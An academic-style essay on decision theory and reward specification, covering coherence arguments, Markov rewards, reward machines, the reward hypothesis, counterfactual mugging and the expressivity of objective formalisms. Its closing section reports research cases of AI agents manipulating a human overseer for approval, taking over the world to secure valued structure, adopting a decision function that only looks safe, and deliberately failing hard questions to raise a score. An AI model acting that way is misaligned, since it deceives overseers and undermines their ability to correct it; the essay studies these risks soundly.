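Describing outcomes more finely also removes cycles for people with much worse explanations for their preferences. In another of Filipović's examples, Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and wants only a high return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are transitive too. Any cycle can be removed this way, so requiring transitivity no longer rules out any pattern of choices.

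Broome argues that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also states this as a requirement of indifference, under which a modeller may draw any distinctions she likes, but the agent must be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Maurice's preferences are consistent under this rule if staying at home really is worse when it is cowardly. Herb's are still inconsistent, assuming that the mere presence of Volkswagen on the list gives him no reason to value a Fiat share differently. The rule would also block the construction for Shah's random table, unless it can be rational to care whether a robot's movements match such a table.

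But to apply the rule, we have to judge which differences are worth caring about. Many decision theorists hold a view they trace to David Hume, that no preference is irrational by itself and that rationality only requires preferences to be consistent with each other. Broome concludes that consistency can't be the only requirement, because without some further judgement about preferences it rules nothing out.

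Filipović thinks the rule fails in ordinary cases. Suppose Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home for another reason: at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after turning down mountaineering. Whether feeling silly makes this a different outcome depends on whether it changes the value of staying at home. That depends in turn on whether Maurice is right to let rejected alternatives affect him like this, which is the question the rule was supposed to settle. If feeling silly counts, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. Filipović prefers to describe outcomes coarsely and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some kinds of decision and not in others.

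James Dreier defended the Humean view in a different way. Maurice can never choose between his two ways of staying at home, because one is available only when Rome is the alternative and the other only when mountaineering is. So no behaviour could reveal a preference between them, and Dreier accepts that behaviour alone can't show that anyone has intransitive preferences. But we can ask people what they were distinguishing. If Herb says that a Fiat share is the same thing to him whatever else is on offer, his preferences are circular by his own account. Asking gives the axioms some force again without requiring a judgement about what is worth wanting. This method is of little use to an observer who has only a record of what an agent did, and it is unclear what asking the twitching robot would mean.

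### Restating moral theories

Moral philosophers use a version of the same construction. Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialize" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes under which act-consequentialism counts the same acts as right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of a theory on which acts are right if they accord with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent keeps the commandments above those in which she breaks one. Both theories count the same acts as right, but they give different explanations of why lying is wrong. Similarly, the function U reproduces what the twitching robot does without explaining it.

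Consequentializing relies on a broad notion of outcome, which covers everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. A broken promise can then make an outcome worse even if it has no bad effects. But common sense also holds that Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. Since two broken promises are worse than one, the ranking of outcomes has to vary with the agent, and Abe's ranking has to give special weight to his own promises. Absolute prohibitions need more than special weight. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* represents a ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

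Some philosophers have speculated that every moral theory has a consequentialist counterpart. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves otherwise for one precise definition. In his model, outcomes are complete possible worlds, and a choice situation consists of an agent and a finite set of worlds she can bring about. A theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every situation, the permitted choices are the top-ranked ones. Brown shows that this is equivalent to three conditions:

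- Agent neutrality: any two agents who face the same set of worlds have the same permitted choices.
- No moral dilemmas: at least one choice is always permitted.
- Dominance: if x is permitted and y is forbidden in one situation, y is forbidden in every situation in which x is available.

A theory violates agent neutrality if it tells Abe to keep Abe's promises and Bert to keep Bert's. Brown considers giving each person a separate ranking, but then nothing determines how one person's worlds compare with another's. If one combined ranking fits the theory, many do, and there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximize. A theory with several absolute prohibitions can violate the second condition, because a person may be unable to avoid breaking one.

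Theories that accept "good enough" violate dominance. Brown's example permits any choice that produces at least 80% of the well-being of every alternative.

| World | Well-being | In the first situation | In the second situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 100 | Permitted | Permitted |
| w₂ | 80 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| w₃ | 120 | Permitted | Not available |
| w₄ | 60 | Not available | Forbidden |

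In the first situation the threshold is 96, so w₁ is permitted and w₂ isn't. In the second it is 80, so w₂ is permitted even though w₁ is still available. No ranking of worlds can produce both results.

The first condition has no effect on a single agent's utility function, but the other two still apply. Suppose Maurice's three preferences determine what he may choose from each pair. When all three options are available, dominance then forbids every one of them, because he prefers the mountains to home, home to Rome, and Rome to the mountains. The second condition rules out this kind of dilemma.

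These limits assume that any set of worlds can form a choice situation for any agent, which Brown calls unrealistic. He concedes that restricting the possible situations might let consequentializers avoid agent neutrality. It would also let them avoid dominance. If a complete world includes the fact that the agent turned down w₃, then no one can bring about that world when w₃ isn't on offer. The two appearances of w₂ in the table are then different worlds, and a ranking can place one below w₁ and the other level with w₁. Like transitivity, dominance restricts choices only if the same outcome can appear in different sets of alternatives.

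### Coarse states, simple functions and added premises

The most direct reply to the construction is to define utility on world-states, not the agent's actions. Shah agrees that the theorem becomes more interesting if outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system has preferences over snapshots. Snapshots also leave out things people care about, such as whether the paperclip robot ever unplugged its stop button.

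The states would also have to be coarse. If the robot keeps an indelible log of everything it does and sees, the final world-state contains the whole history, and U becomes a function of that state. Scuff marks and warm motors preserve some of the same information. The modeller therefore has to decide which traces of the past to ignore, and the theorem gives no criterion for choosing them. Even on coarse states, a function that assigns 0 to everything makes every policy optimal, including twitching. To exclude the twitching robot, the modeller also has to assume that the agent cares about something in the state that twitching doesn't bring about.

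The restriction to coarse states is a stipulation, though evidence can show that it fits a particular kind of agent. If engineers train a system by scoring the results at the end of each run, training will tend to weed out behaviour that spends money only to end up back where it started. This is a valid argument, but it concerns how the system came about, and it depends on what the engineers score. If they also scored how the system reached its results, they would be selecting for something else.

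A second reply is to keep the fine domain but require the utility function to be simple. This has some force against the random table, because the function U for such a policy is as long as the table. Suppose an agent has two possible actions at each step and receives one of two signals after each action. A table that covers every sequence of signals over 20 steps needs 2²⁰ − 1 entries, about a million. A table for 300 steps needs more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no physical agent could store it or a utility function that spells it out.

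But simplicity doesn't exclude Shah's other two agents. "1 if every action is a twitch, otherwise 0" is about as short as a utility function can be, and the rule about the letter "A" isn't much longer. Shah himself expects that an agent with an explicitly represented utility function would be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be fairly simple and simple functions seem likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. That is a reasonable guess about the functions people would write down, but it isn't a consequence of the axioms. (A popular way to enforce simplicity is to make utility a sum of Markov rewards, numbers that each depend only on the latest transition.)

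The third reply drops the claim that the theorem restricts behaviour by itself. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence constrains the combination of an agent's behaviour and the preferences and beliefs it actually has. Preferences that an observer might invent to make the behaviour coherent are irrelevant if the agent doesn't have them. An agent that wants only items and money, and notices that it has paid three pennies to get back to A, has a reason to change its behaviour, even though the same trades would be coherent for an agent that valued round trips.

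I find no stipulation about the domain in this reply, because the domain consists of whatever the agent in fact distinguishes.

Choosing how finely to describe outcomes requires a factual premise about which outcomes the agent distinguishes. Designers who wrote a system's utility function can check this by looking at the function's inputs. If the system's preferences came from training, someone has to find out what it distinguishes, and its behaviour so far will fit many answers.

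## World-states or whole trajectories

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, usually keeps utility functions simple by building them from Markov rewards. With S for the set of world-states and A for the set of actions, a Markov reward function has the type

R: S × A × S → ℝ.

Its inputs are the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. If a trajectory τ passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, … with the actions a₀, a₁, …, its return is

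G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ · R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² · R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …,

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is 0.9 and each clip earns 1, three clips in the first three steps are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A discount below 1 keeps the sum finite when a run never ends, but it also commits the agent to a preference. At 0.9, a penalty of 10 that is 22 steps away counts for less than one clip now.

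A return is one kind of function on trajectories. A utility function φ on final states is a special case of an undiscounted return. If every transition from s to s′ earns a reward of φ(s′) − φ(s), the intermediate terms cancel and the return is φ(last state) − φ(first state).

The paperclip robot's third utility function was the number of clips, minus 10 if the stop button was ever out of its socket. A Markov reward can come close to this by giving 1 for each clip and −10 for each transition in which the robot unplugs the button. Without discounting, "comply", "picture" and "disconnect" still get 3, 0 and −5. The two functions differ if the robot unplugs the button twice, because the Markov rewards then deduct 20. No other Markov reward fixes this, because unplugging the button and plugging it back in returns the robot to the same state, so the loop gets the same total reward every time.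 To match the utility function, the reward would have to deduct 10 for the first loop and nothing for the second. Discounting would shrink the second deduction without removing it.

| The robot's preference | Function of the final state | Sum of Markov rewards | Any function of the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| More clips at the end | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 off each time it unplugs the button | No | Yes | Yes |
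| 10 off if the button was ever out, however often | No | No | Yes |

### What the state records

Whether an agent cares about states or trajectories depends on what a state records. Suppose the state includes a flag that switches on when the button first comes out and never switches off. The agent's utility, which is the number of clips minus 10 if the flag is on, is then a function of the final state. It is also a sum of Markov rewards, because the reward for the transition that switches on the flag can include the whole deduction. The preference is the same as before, but it now concerns states.

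The robot also needs the flag to choose its actions. When the button is in its socket, unplugging it carries a penalty of 10 if it has never been out before and no penalty if it has. A robot that sees only the clips and the socket can't tell which case it is in.

In the extreme case, the state is the entire past. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that any utility function u on histories then becomes a sum of rewards. If t is the latest transition and h is the history before it, let

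r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

The rewards add up to the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty history, because the intermediate utilities cancel. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to split any score for a whole trajectory into a reward for each step, which depends on the trajectory up to that step.

Recording history in the state takes memory. One flag doubles the number of states, and k independent flags multiply it by 2ᵏ. A robot with three actions and ten possible observations per step has 30¹⁰ possible ten-step histories, about 590 trillion. Learning also becomes harder, because a learner that estimates a separate value for every history never returns to the same one within a run, so it can't reuse what it has just learned. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues,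 2021) gives this as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

A state rarely has to record everything, though. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) groups two histories together if they end in the same world-state and leave the agent with the same preferences among policies from then on. The robot's state then has to record only the world-state and the flag. Other preferences can require infinitely many groups, even when the environment has finitely many states.

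### Reward machines

If a finite number of groups is enough, a reward machine can keep track of them. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward machine as a finite set of machine states M with a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events happen, and a rule for the reward in each state.

Their example is a robot that has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations. The machine starts in a state that gives no reward and moves to a second state when the robot gets the coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in the second state, it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends. If it steps on a decoration at any point, the task ends with no reward. The robot makes the same movement into the office with or without coffee but is rewarded only if it has the coffee, so the reward isn't Markov on the robot's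 locations, though it is Markov on S × M, the set of pairs of a world-state and a machine state. The paperclip robot's flag is a machine with two states, "never out" and "has been out".

Toro Icarte and colleagues also give the learner access to the machine. From a single step in the building, the learner can compute the reward that step would have earned in every machine state, and in their experiments methods that did this needed less experience to find good policies. An agent that can't observe the machine state has to reconstruct it from memory. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026), adding the exact machine state to the agent's observation makes the task Markov again.

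A reward machine has finite memory, so it can only distinguish histories by patterns that regular expressions can describe. Because it can't count without limit, no reward machine can check whether an arbitrarily long run contains as many red clips as blue ones, although a large enough machine can do this for runs up to a fixed length.

### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be treated as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Whether this holds depends on what a goal is. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, note that it's true if a goal is just one desired policy that picks an action for each state. We can reward each prescribed action, as in Shah's construction for the twitching robot, but this gives no guidance on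 which of two imperfect policies is better.

The hypothesis is a stronger claim if a goal is a complete ranking of lotteries over trajectories. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms then provide a utility for each trajectory, but turning those utilities into Markov rewards takes a further axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add memorylessness, which requires that the agent's preference between two lotteries starting from the same state doesn't depend on how the agent reached that state.

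Their proof shows where discounts come from. Take any transition t. By memorylessness, the agent ranks the continuations after t exactly as it would rank them on their own. The two rankings therefore have the same utility function, up to a positive affine change. If τ is a continuation, this means that

u(t followed by τ) = r(t) + m(t) · u(τ),

with m(t) greater than 0. The number r(t) is a reward, and m(t) scales everything that comes later, as a discount does. Since the argument treats each transition separately, nothing forces the multipliers of different transitions to be equal.

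Suppose the operator announces during a run that she'll pay only half as much for later clips. The robot still prefers more clips to fewer, so its preferences among continuations don't change, but four clips after the announcement are worth as much as two without it. The transition in which she announces this has m = ½. Unless the state records the announcement, a plain sum of rewards can't represent the drop in value, because making a clip is the same transition before and after.

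Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a plain sum by replacing memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Under this axiom, the past of one part of a lottery can change without affecting the comparison even when the other parts differ, which forces every m(t) to be 1. A still stronger axiom, path-obliviousness, requires that only the first and last states matter, and yields the difference φ(last state) − φ(first state). They suggest path-obliviousness suits chess and freestyle swimming but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

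Three years earlier, Pitis had reached a similar formula from preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. The main added axiom is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank its later policies the same way just before and just after it takes an action. Two other axioms make the agent indifferent to actions it would never get to take and limit the importance of the distant future. In Pitis's example, a walker follows a cliff forever along a low, middle or high path, with utilities of 100, 0 and 50 respectively. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back. Pitis also assigns utilities to some routes that mix the paths. All these values satisfy the axioms, but no model with one state per path and a fixed discount fits them all.

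Bowling and colleagues start from lotteries over histories. Their axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires each transition t to have a discount γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for any lotteries A and B,

u(t followed by A) − u(t followed by B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

The axiom requires indifference between two mixtures, so it is stated only in terms of preferences. If γ(t) is 1, one mixture gives an even chance of "t, then A" or B, and the other gives an even chance of "t, then B" or A, where A and B are lotteries. The agent goes through t with the same probability in both mixtures and must be indifferent to whether t comes before A or before B.

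| Source | What the agent ranks | Main axiom added | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | Lotteries over pairs of a state and a policy | Dynamic consistency | Positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over trajectories | Memorylessness | Positive, can exceed 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over trajectories | Additivity | Always 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over histories | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 |

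Earlier theorists argued against discounts above 1. If some action multiplied all later utility by more than 1, repeating it often enough before a worthwhile future would push utility past any limit. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player cannot keep moving the same pawn to the same square, and that an agent needs no preferences about impossible trajectories.

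Bowling and colleagues also have to connect preferences about histories with preferences about policies. They assume that one policy is at least as good as another if, from some time on, the agent always likes the first policy's lottery over histories at least as much as the second's. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats this as a separate assumption about what preferences and values mean, and leaves a full study of the alternatives to future work.

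### One red tray and one blue tray

Suppose the robot fills two trays, each with either red or blue clips, and the operator wants one tray of each colour, in either order. If the first tray is red, blue is better for the second, so temporal γ-indifference requires u(blue second) > u(red second). If the first tray is blue, it requires the opposite, and no choice of discounts satisfies both inequalities.

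Her preference still satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a utility of 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction, arguing that if the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. But the colour of the first tray may matter to the operator even if it affects nothing that happens later, so a state that omits it can be enough for predicting futures but not for comparing them. The added axiom is therefore better understood as a condition on how the modeller describes states than as a condition of rationality.

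Abel and colleagues use a preference of this form to show the limits of Markov rewards. In the robot's case, the two trays are the states and the two colours are the actions. The robot moves back and forth between the trays on a fixed schedule, whatever colour it uses. Write "12" for the policy of using red (action 1) at the first tray and blue (action 2) at the second, and similarly for "21", "11" and "22". Let d₁ and d₂ be the total discounted visits to each tray, so that a visit at step k counts as γᵏ. The expected return J of each policy is then a sum over the two states:

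- J(12) = d₁ · R(first, red) + d₂ · R(second, blue)
- J(21) = d₁ · R(first, blue) + d₂ · R(second, red)
- J(11) = d₁ · R(first, red) + d₂ · R(second, red)
- J(22) = d₁ · R(first, blue) + d₂ · R(second, blue)

The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

J(12) + J(21) = J(11) + J(22).

If 12 and 21 were both better than 11 and 22, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward makes exactly 12 and 21 the best policies, even if one is allowed to be slightly better than the other. Rewarding red at the first tray and blue at the second makes 12 the best policy but 21 the worst.

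This equation can fail if the robot's actions affect which tray it visits next. Even then, Abel and colleagues show that no choice of transitions or discount makes 12 and 21 optimal without also making 11 or 22 optimal. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, each takes an optimal action in every state it reaches, so at least one of 11 and 22 does too.

Adding information to the state solves the problem, as it did for the stop button. If the state includes the last colour the robot used, a reward of 1 for switching colours favours 12 and 21. Vector-valued rewards also work. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), they can single out any set of deterministic policies.

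The two-tray case isn't a rare exception. Abel and colleagues also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They tested small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no Markov reward that made exactly those policies optimal, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any finite environment, their polynomial-time algorithm finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The result applies only to that environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

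### Best attempts and steady results

Some common objectives make an agent's best action depend on the rewards it has already received. *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that get k attempts at a task and keep only the best result. In one example, a safe action earns ½ and a risky one earns 1 with probability ¼ and nothing otherwise. If the first attempt earned ½, a risky second attempt raises the expected best result to ¼ · 1 + ¾ · ½ = 5/8, while a safe one leaves it at ½. If the first attempt earned nothing, the safe action is better, because its expected result is ½ and the risky action's is ¼. The paper proves that policies that use the history can beat Markov policies by a constant factor on this objective.

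Other recent work builds dependence on the past into the model. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), a human evaluator's return function takes a whole trajectory as input and need not split into Markov rewards. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the next observation and each reward depend on the entire history, and uses the best history-dependent policy as its benchmark. Neither model requires Markov rewards, but the objective in both is still an expected value.

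Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can't express most tasks that involve several objectives, an attitude to risk, or conditions on what the agent could do as well as what it does. For some attitudes to risk, extra memory isn't enough either. An example is a task in which chance first gives an agent 0 or 1 with equal probability, the agent then chooses to add 0 or 1, and its designer scores each policy by its mean total minus three times the variance.

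| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always add 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Always add 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Add the opposite of the first number | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best policy has to remember the first number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a case like this, attributes the failure to temporal γ-indifference, and overcomes it by adding the missing information to the state. A Markov reward can then favour the best policy, but it still can't reproduce the designer's ranking of lotteries, because that ranking also violates independence. The ranking depends on variance, which is a property of all the results a policy might produce, and a single trajectory contains only one of them. For example, a guaranteed total of 1 scores 1 and a guaranteed total of 0 scores 0, so the first is preferred. If each is mixed half and half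 with a guaranteed total of 0, the first becomes an even chance of 0 or 1 and scores −0.25, while the second still scores 0. Expected utility doesn't allow this reversal, so no utility function on these trajectories represents the designer's ranking, however much of the past each state records.

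## Policies as the domain

A designer who scores policies by their mean minus three times their variance can't assign that score to single trajectories, but she can assign it to policies. With Π for the set of policies, her utility function then has the type

J: Π → ℝ.

The options an agent chooses between, whether single actions or whole policies, need not be the domain of its utility function. An agent can choose a policy and still care only about what happens in the world. The formula for EV(π) describes such an agent, which values a policy only for the trajectories the policy makes likely.

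### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) imagines a being called Omega that is honest and can predict what anyone would do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. She learns all this after the coin has landed tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
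|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 10,000 | −100 | ½ · 10,000 + ½ · (−100) = 4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilities in the table are sums of money, so they depend on what happens and not on the policy itself. The policy affects only the probabilities Pr(τ | π). Usually a policy affects a trajectory through the actions the agent takes along it, but on heads this person takes no action. Her policy for tails still determines whether she gets $10,000, because Omega acts on its prediction of what she would do. The two policies therefore lead to different trajectories, and a utility function on trajectories can assign these different values.

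Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and gains nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, both causal and evidential decision theory then recommend refusing. Paying isn't good news either, since the agent already knows how the coin landed. But according to the wiki page *Updateless Decision Theory*, followers of either theory would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. Nesov notes that a person who knew about the deal in advance could sign a contract to lose $1,000 if she refused, so that paying would be cheaper on tails. His case rules this out because she learns of the deal only after the coin has landed.

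An agent that follows updateless decision theory pays. It chooses the policy that looks best given the beliefs it held before observing anything, and follows that policy whatever it later learns. Wei Dai, who proposed the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, models the world as a computer program that calls the agent as a subroutine, possibly in several places. The agent's preferences are about how that program runs. McAllister (2011) formalizes the theory in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* and lists the "execution histories" each program might produce, which play the role of trajectories. So an updateless agent chooses a policy, but its utility function still takes worlds as input.

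A comment under Nesov's post shows that the value of the paying policy depends on which predictor a person is likely to meet. It adds another predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If a person will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 · (1 − p) and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000 · p. Paying is better only if p is below 99/299, or about 33%.

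Nesov leaves open whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. One commenter objects that it seems wrong to keep using an old prior after learning something relevant. Others reply that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays has to pay when the time comes. The two sides disagree about which probabilities to use, but both can accept the same utility function on money.

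### When nobody reads the policy

The two paperclip robots differ only in how they would respond to a button press that never happens. Nothing in their environment predicts that response, so a utility function on trajectories assigns them equal utility, even when the choice is between whole policies. A utility function on policies can assign 1 to the robot that would stop and 0 to the robot that would carry on.

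The larger domain also makes it easier to fit a utility function to any behaviour. For any policy π\*, let J(π) = 1 if π is π\*, and 0 otherwise. Then π\* is the only optimal policy, even if it is randomized. The mother with one treat and two children can assign 1 to tossing a coin and 0 to giving the treat directly to either child, without including fairness in the description of the outcomes.

### Seventeen ways to state an objective

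*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 formalisms for stating an objective by the rankings of policies they can produce. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The paper determines whether the first formalism can express the second for all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

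Subramani and colleagues rank policies rather than only identifying the best ones, because training often fails to find the best policy. The objective then has to distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. A ranking also contains more information than a set of acceptable policies, which doesn't order the acceptable policies or the unacceptable ones.

The table shows five of the 17, with a ranking that each one cannot express.

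| What the objective specifies | Type | A ranking it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov rewards and a discount | S × A × S → ℝ | One red tray and one blue tray, in either order |
| A value for each trajectory, then averaged | trajectories → ℝ | "Probability at least ½, and no credit for more" |
| A value for each lottery over trajectories | lotteries → ℝ | Stopping over carrying on, if no press ever comes |
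| A value for each policy | Π → ℝ | Some lexicographic rankings |
| The ranking of policies itself | a complete, transitive ranking of Π | None |

Other formalisms can't be ranked in a single order of expressive power. In linear temporal logic, an objective is a sentence about the trajectory, such as "the robot eventually uses each of its three tools", and a policy's value is the probability that the sentence comes true. On an endless run, a policy scores 1 if it gives every tool a fixed positive chance at each step, however small, but 0 if there is a tool it never uses. Discounted Markov rewards and reward machines can't express this jump, because under them a tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in its value. When neither the policies nor the environment involve chance, however, Markov rewards can put three policies in strict order and temporal logic can't, because the sentence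 is either true or false for each policy.

### At least half

Suppose the paperclip robot chooses once between recycled and new wire. Its operator wants it to choose recycled wire with probability at least ½ and doesn't care how far above ½ the probability goes.

If the reward is 1 for recycled wire and 0 for new wire, the expected return is p, the probability of choosing recycled wire. Mapping this expected return to 1 if p is at least ½ and to 0 otherwise produces the operator's ranking.

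No function f on trajectories can do this. She prefers certain recycled wire to certain new wire, so f(recycled) has to be greater than f(new). She is also indifferent between certain recycled wire and an even chance of either, so

f(recycled) = ½ · f(recycled) + ½ · f(new),

which requires the two values to be equal. The cause is the order of operations. Since f assigns its values before the averaging, the value of a policy is a straight line in p, and a straight line can't rise and then become flat.

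A function on trajectories also can't express the reverse of the mother's preference for tossing a coin, because a straight line can't dip in the middle. Regularized reinforcement learning can produce this reverse preference by adding a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities. In one of the paper's proofs, this term penalizes randomness, so if both kinds of wire earn the same reward, always choosing either one is better than any mixture.

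### Occupancy measures

Many of the proofs use a policy's occupancy measure, which records how much the policy uses each transition. Its entry for moving from state s to state s′ by action a is

m(π)[s, a, s′] = the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ · Pr(step t goes from s to s′ by action a | π).

Suppose the robot fills one tray and then another, tossing a coin for the colour each time, with a discount of 0.9. The occupancy measure's entry for red at the first tray is ½, and its entry for red at the second is 0.9 · ½ = 0.45. The expected return for any Markov reward with the same discount is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return for every such reward.

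Subramani and colleagues restrict their comparison to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to stationary policies, which choose action probabilities from the current state alone. They prove that two such policies have the same occupancy measure if and only if they produce the same lottery over trajectories. Functions of occupancy measures can therefore express exactly the same rankings of these policies as functions of trajectory lotteries. So can functions of a list of expected returns, if each possible transition can have its own reward function. With ten states and three actions, that could mean 10 · 3 · 10 = 300 reward functions.

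None of these objectives can distinguish policies that differ only in states they never visit. In the paper's example, one action in the starting state leads back to that state and another leads to a second state. Two policies always take the first action in the starting state but would behave differently in the second state. Their trajectories are identical, so every reward function gives them the same return, and any function of those returns gives them the same value. They differ only in the policies themselves, as do the robot that would stop and the robot that would carry on.

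A function on policies also has a limit. Suppose the robot leaves the stop button plugged in with probability p, and then makes a clip with probability q. The operator prefers the policy with the higher p, however small the difference, and compares q only when p is equal. This ranking is lexicographic, like the order of words in a dictionary.

Suppose some J represented it. For each p, J would have to be higher at q = 1 than at q = 0, so there would be a gap between the two values. The gap for a higher p would lie entirely above the gap for a lower one, so no two gaps would overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, so each p would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so J can't exist.

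The problem arises only when policies can be randomized. If p and q could only be 0 or 1, there would be four policies, and the values 3, 2, 1 and 0 would rank them correctly. A direct ranking of occupancy measures can express the full lexicographic preference but not a preference about unvisited states. Neither such a ranking nor a function on policies can express everything the other can.

### What carries over to practice

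Subramani and colleagues chose stationary policies because common learning algorithms such as Q-learning produce them. Their results showing that one formalism can't express another also hold for policies that depend on the past, but some of their positive results don't. Suppose one robot tosses a coin for the colour of the first tray and uses the other colour for the second, while another robot tosses a coin for each tray. Both have the same occupancy measure, with entries of ½ at the first tray and 0.45 at the second. But the first robot always ends up with one tray of each colour, while the second does so only half the time. A reward machine that records the first colour can rank the first robot's policy higher, which no ranking of occupancy measures can do.

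Being able to express an objective also doesn't guarantee being able to train on it. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the formalisms at the top of their hierarchy are tractable to optimize in general, though they don't test this. Some of their equivalences rely on constructions that no computer could implement exactly. To express an arbitrary function on trajectories with a single Markov reward, they choose the reward so that every infinite trajectory has a different return, then apply an arbitrary function to the return. A computer stores numbers to limited precision, so it can't distinguish all those returns.

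### Agents that value their own decision function

Xu and Hubinger, in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, describe an agent whose utility function applies to its own way of deciding. They model an agent with four maps: "observe" turns states of the environment into observations, "orient" turns observations into internal states, "decide" turns internal states into actions, and "execute" turns actions into changes in the environment. With I for the set of internal states,

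decide: I → A,

so "decide" is a policy that depends on the agent's internal state. A structural agent considers every possible decide function, finds the one to which its utility function gives the highest value, and takes whatever action that function prescribes.

Xu and Hubinger keep this kind of utility separate from the way the agent makes decisions, which produces four combinations.

| | Utility on what happens | Utility on the agent's own structure |
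|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions | An ordinary planner, which refuses Omega | An agent that might rewrite its own code |
| Chooses a decide function | An updateless agent, which pays Omega | A pure structural agent |

They argue that the agent in the top right would take over the world to secure the structure it values, unless it cared only about the immediate future. They regard reasoning about the consequences of one's actions as intrinsically dangerous, and they hope the pure structural agent avoids it.

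In one of their examples, an agent picks whichever action will get the most approval from a human overseer. This gives it a reason to manipulate her, for instance by persuading her that it is conscious and deserves reward. A structural agent instead implements the decide function that she approves of most. A function that openly manipulates her would get low approval, so the agent has no direct reason to use one. The agent might still implement a function that only looks safe.

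The difference between these agents may not show in their behaviour. Xu and Hubinger construct an agent that cares only about its present action and assigns utility 1 to whatever action the best decide function prescribes in its current internal state. It behaves exactly like the structural agent, although it works differently internally. Anyone who wants the structural version for its way of reasoning would have to check how the system makes decisions.

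A structural agent also needs a way to weigh its responses to different inputs. Suppose its utility is the share of questions it answers correctly. It gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and people ask equal numbers of each, so it scores ½ · 0.99 + ½ · 0.6 = 79.5%. If it failed every hard question on purpose, people might learn to ask it easy questions 95% of the time, and its score would then rise to 0.95 · 0.99 ≈ 94%.

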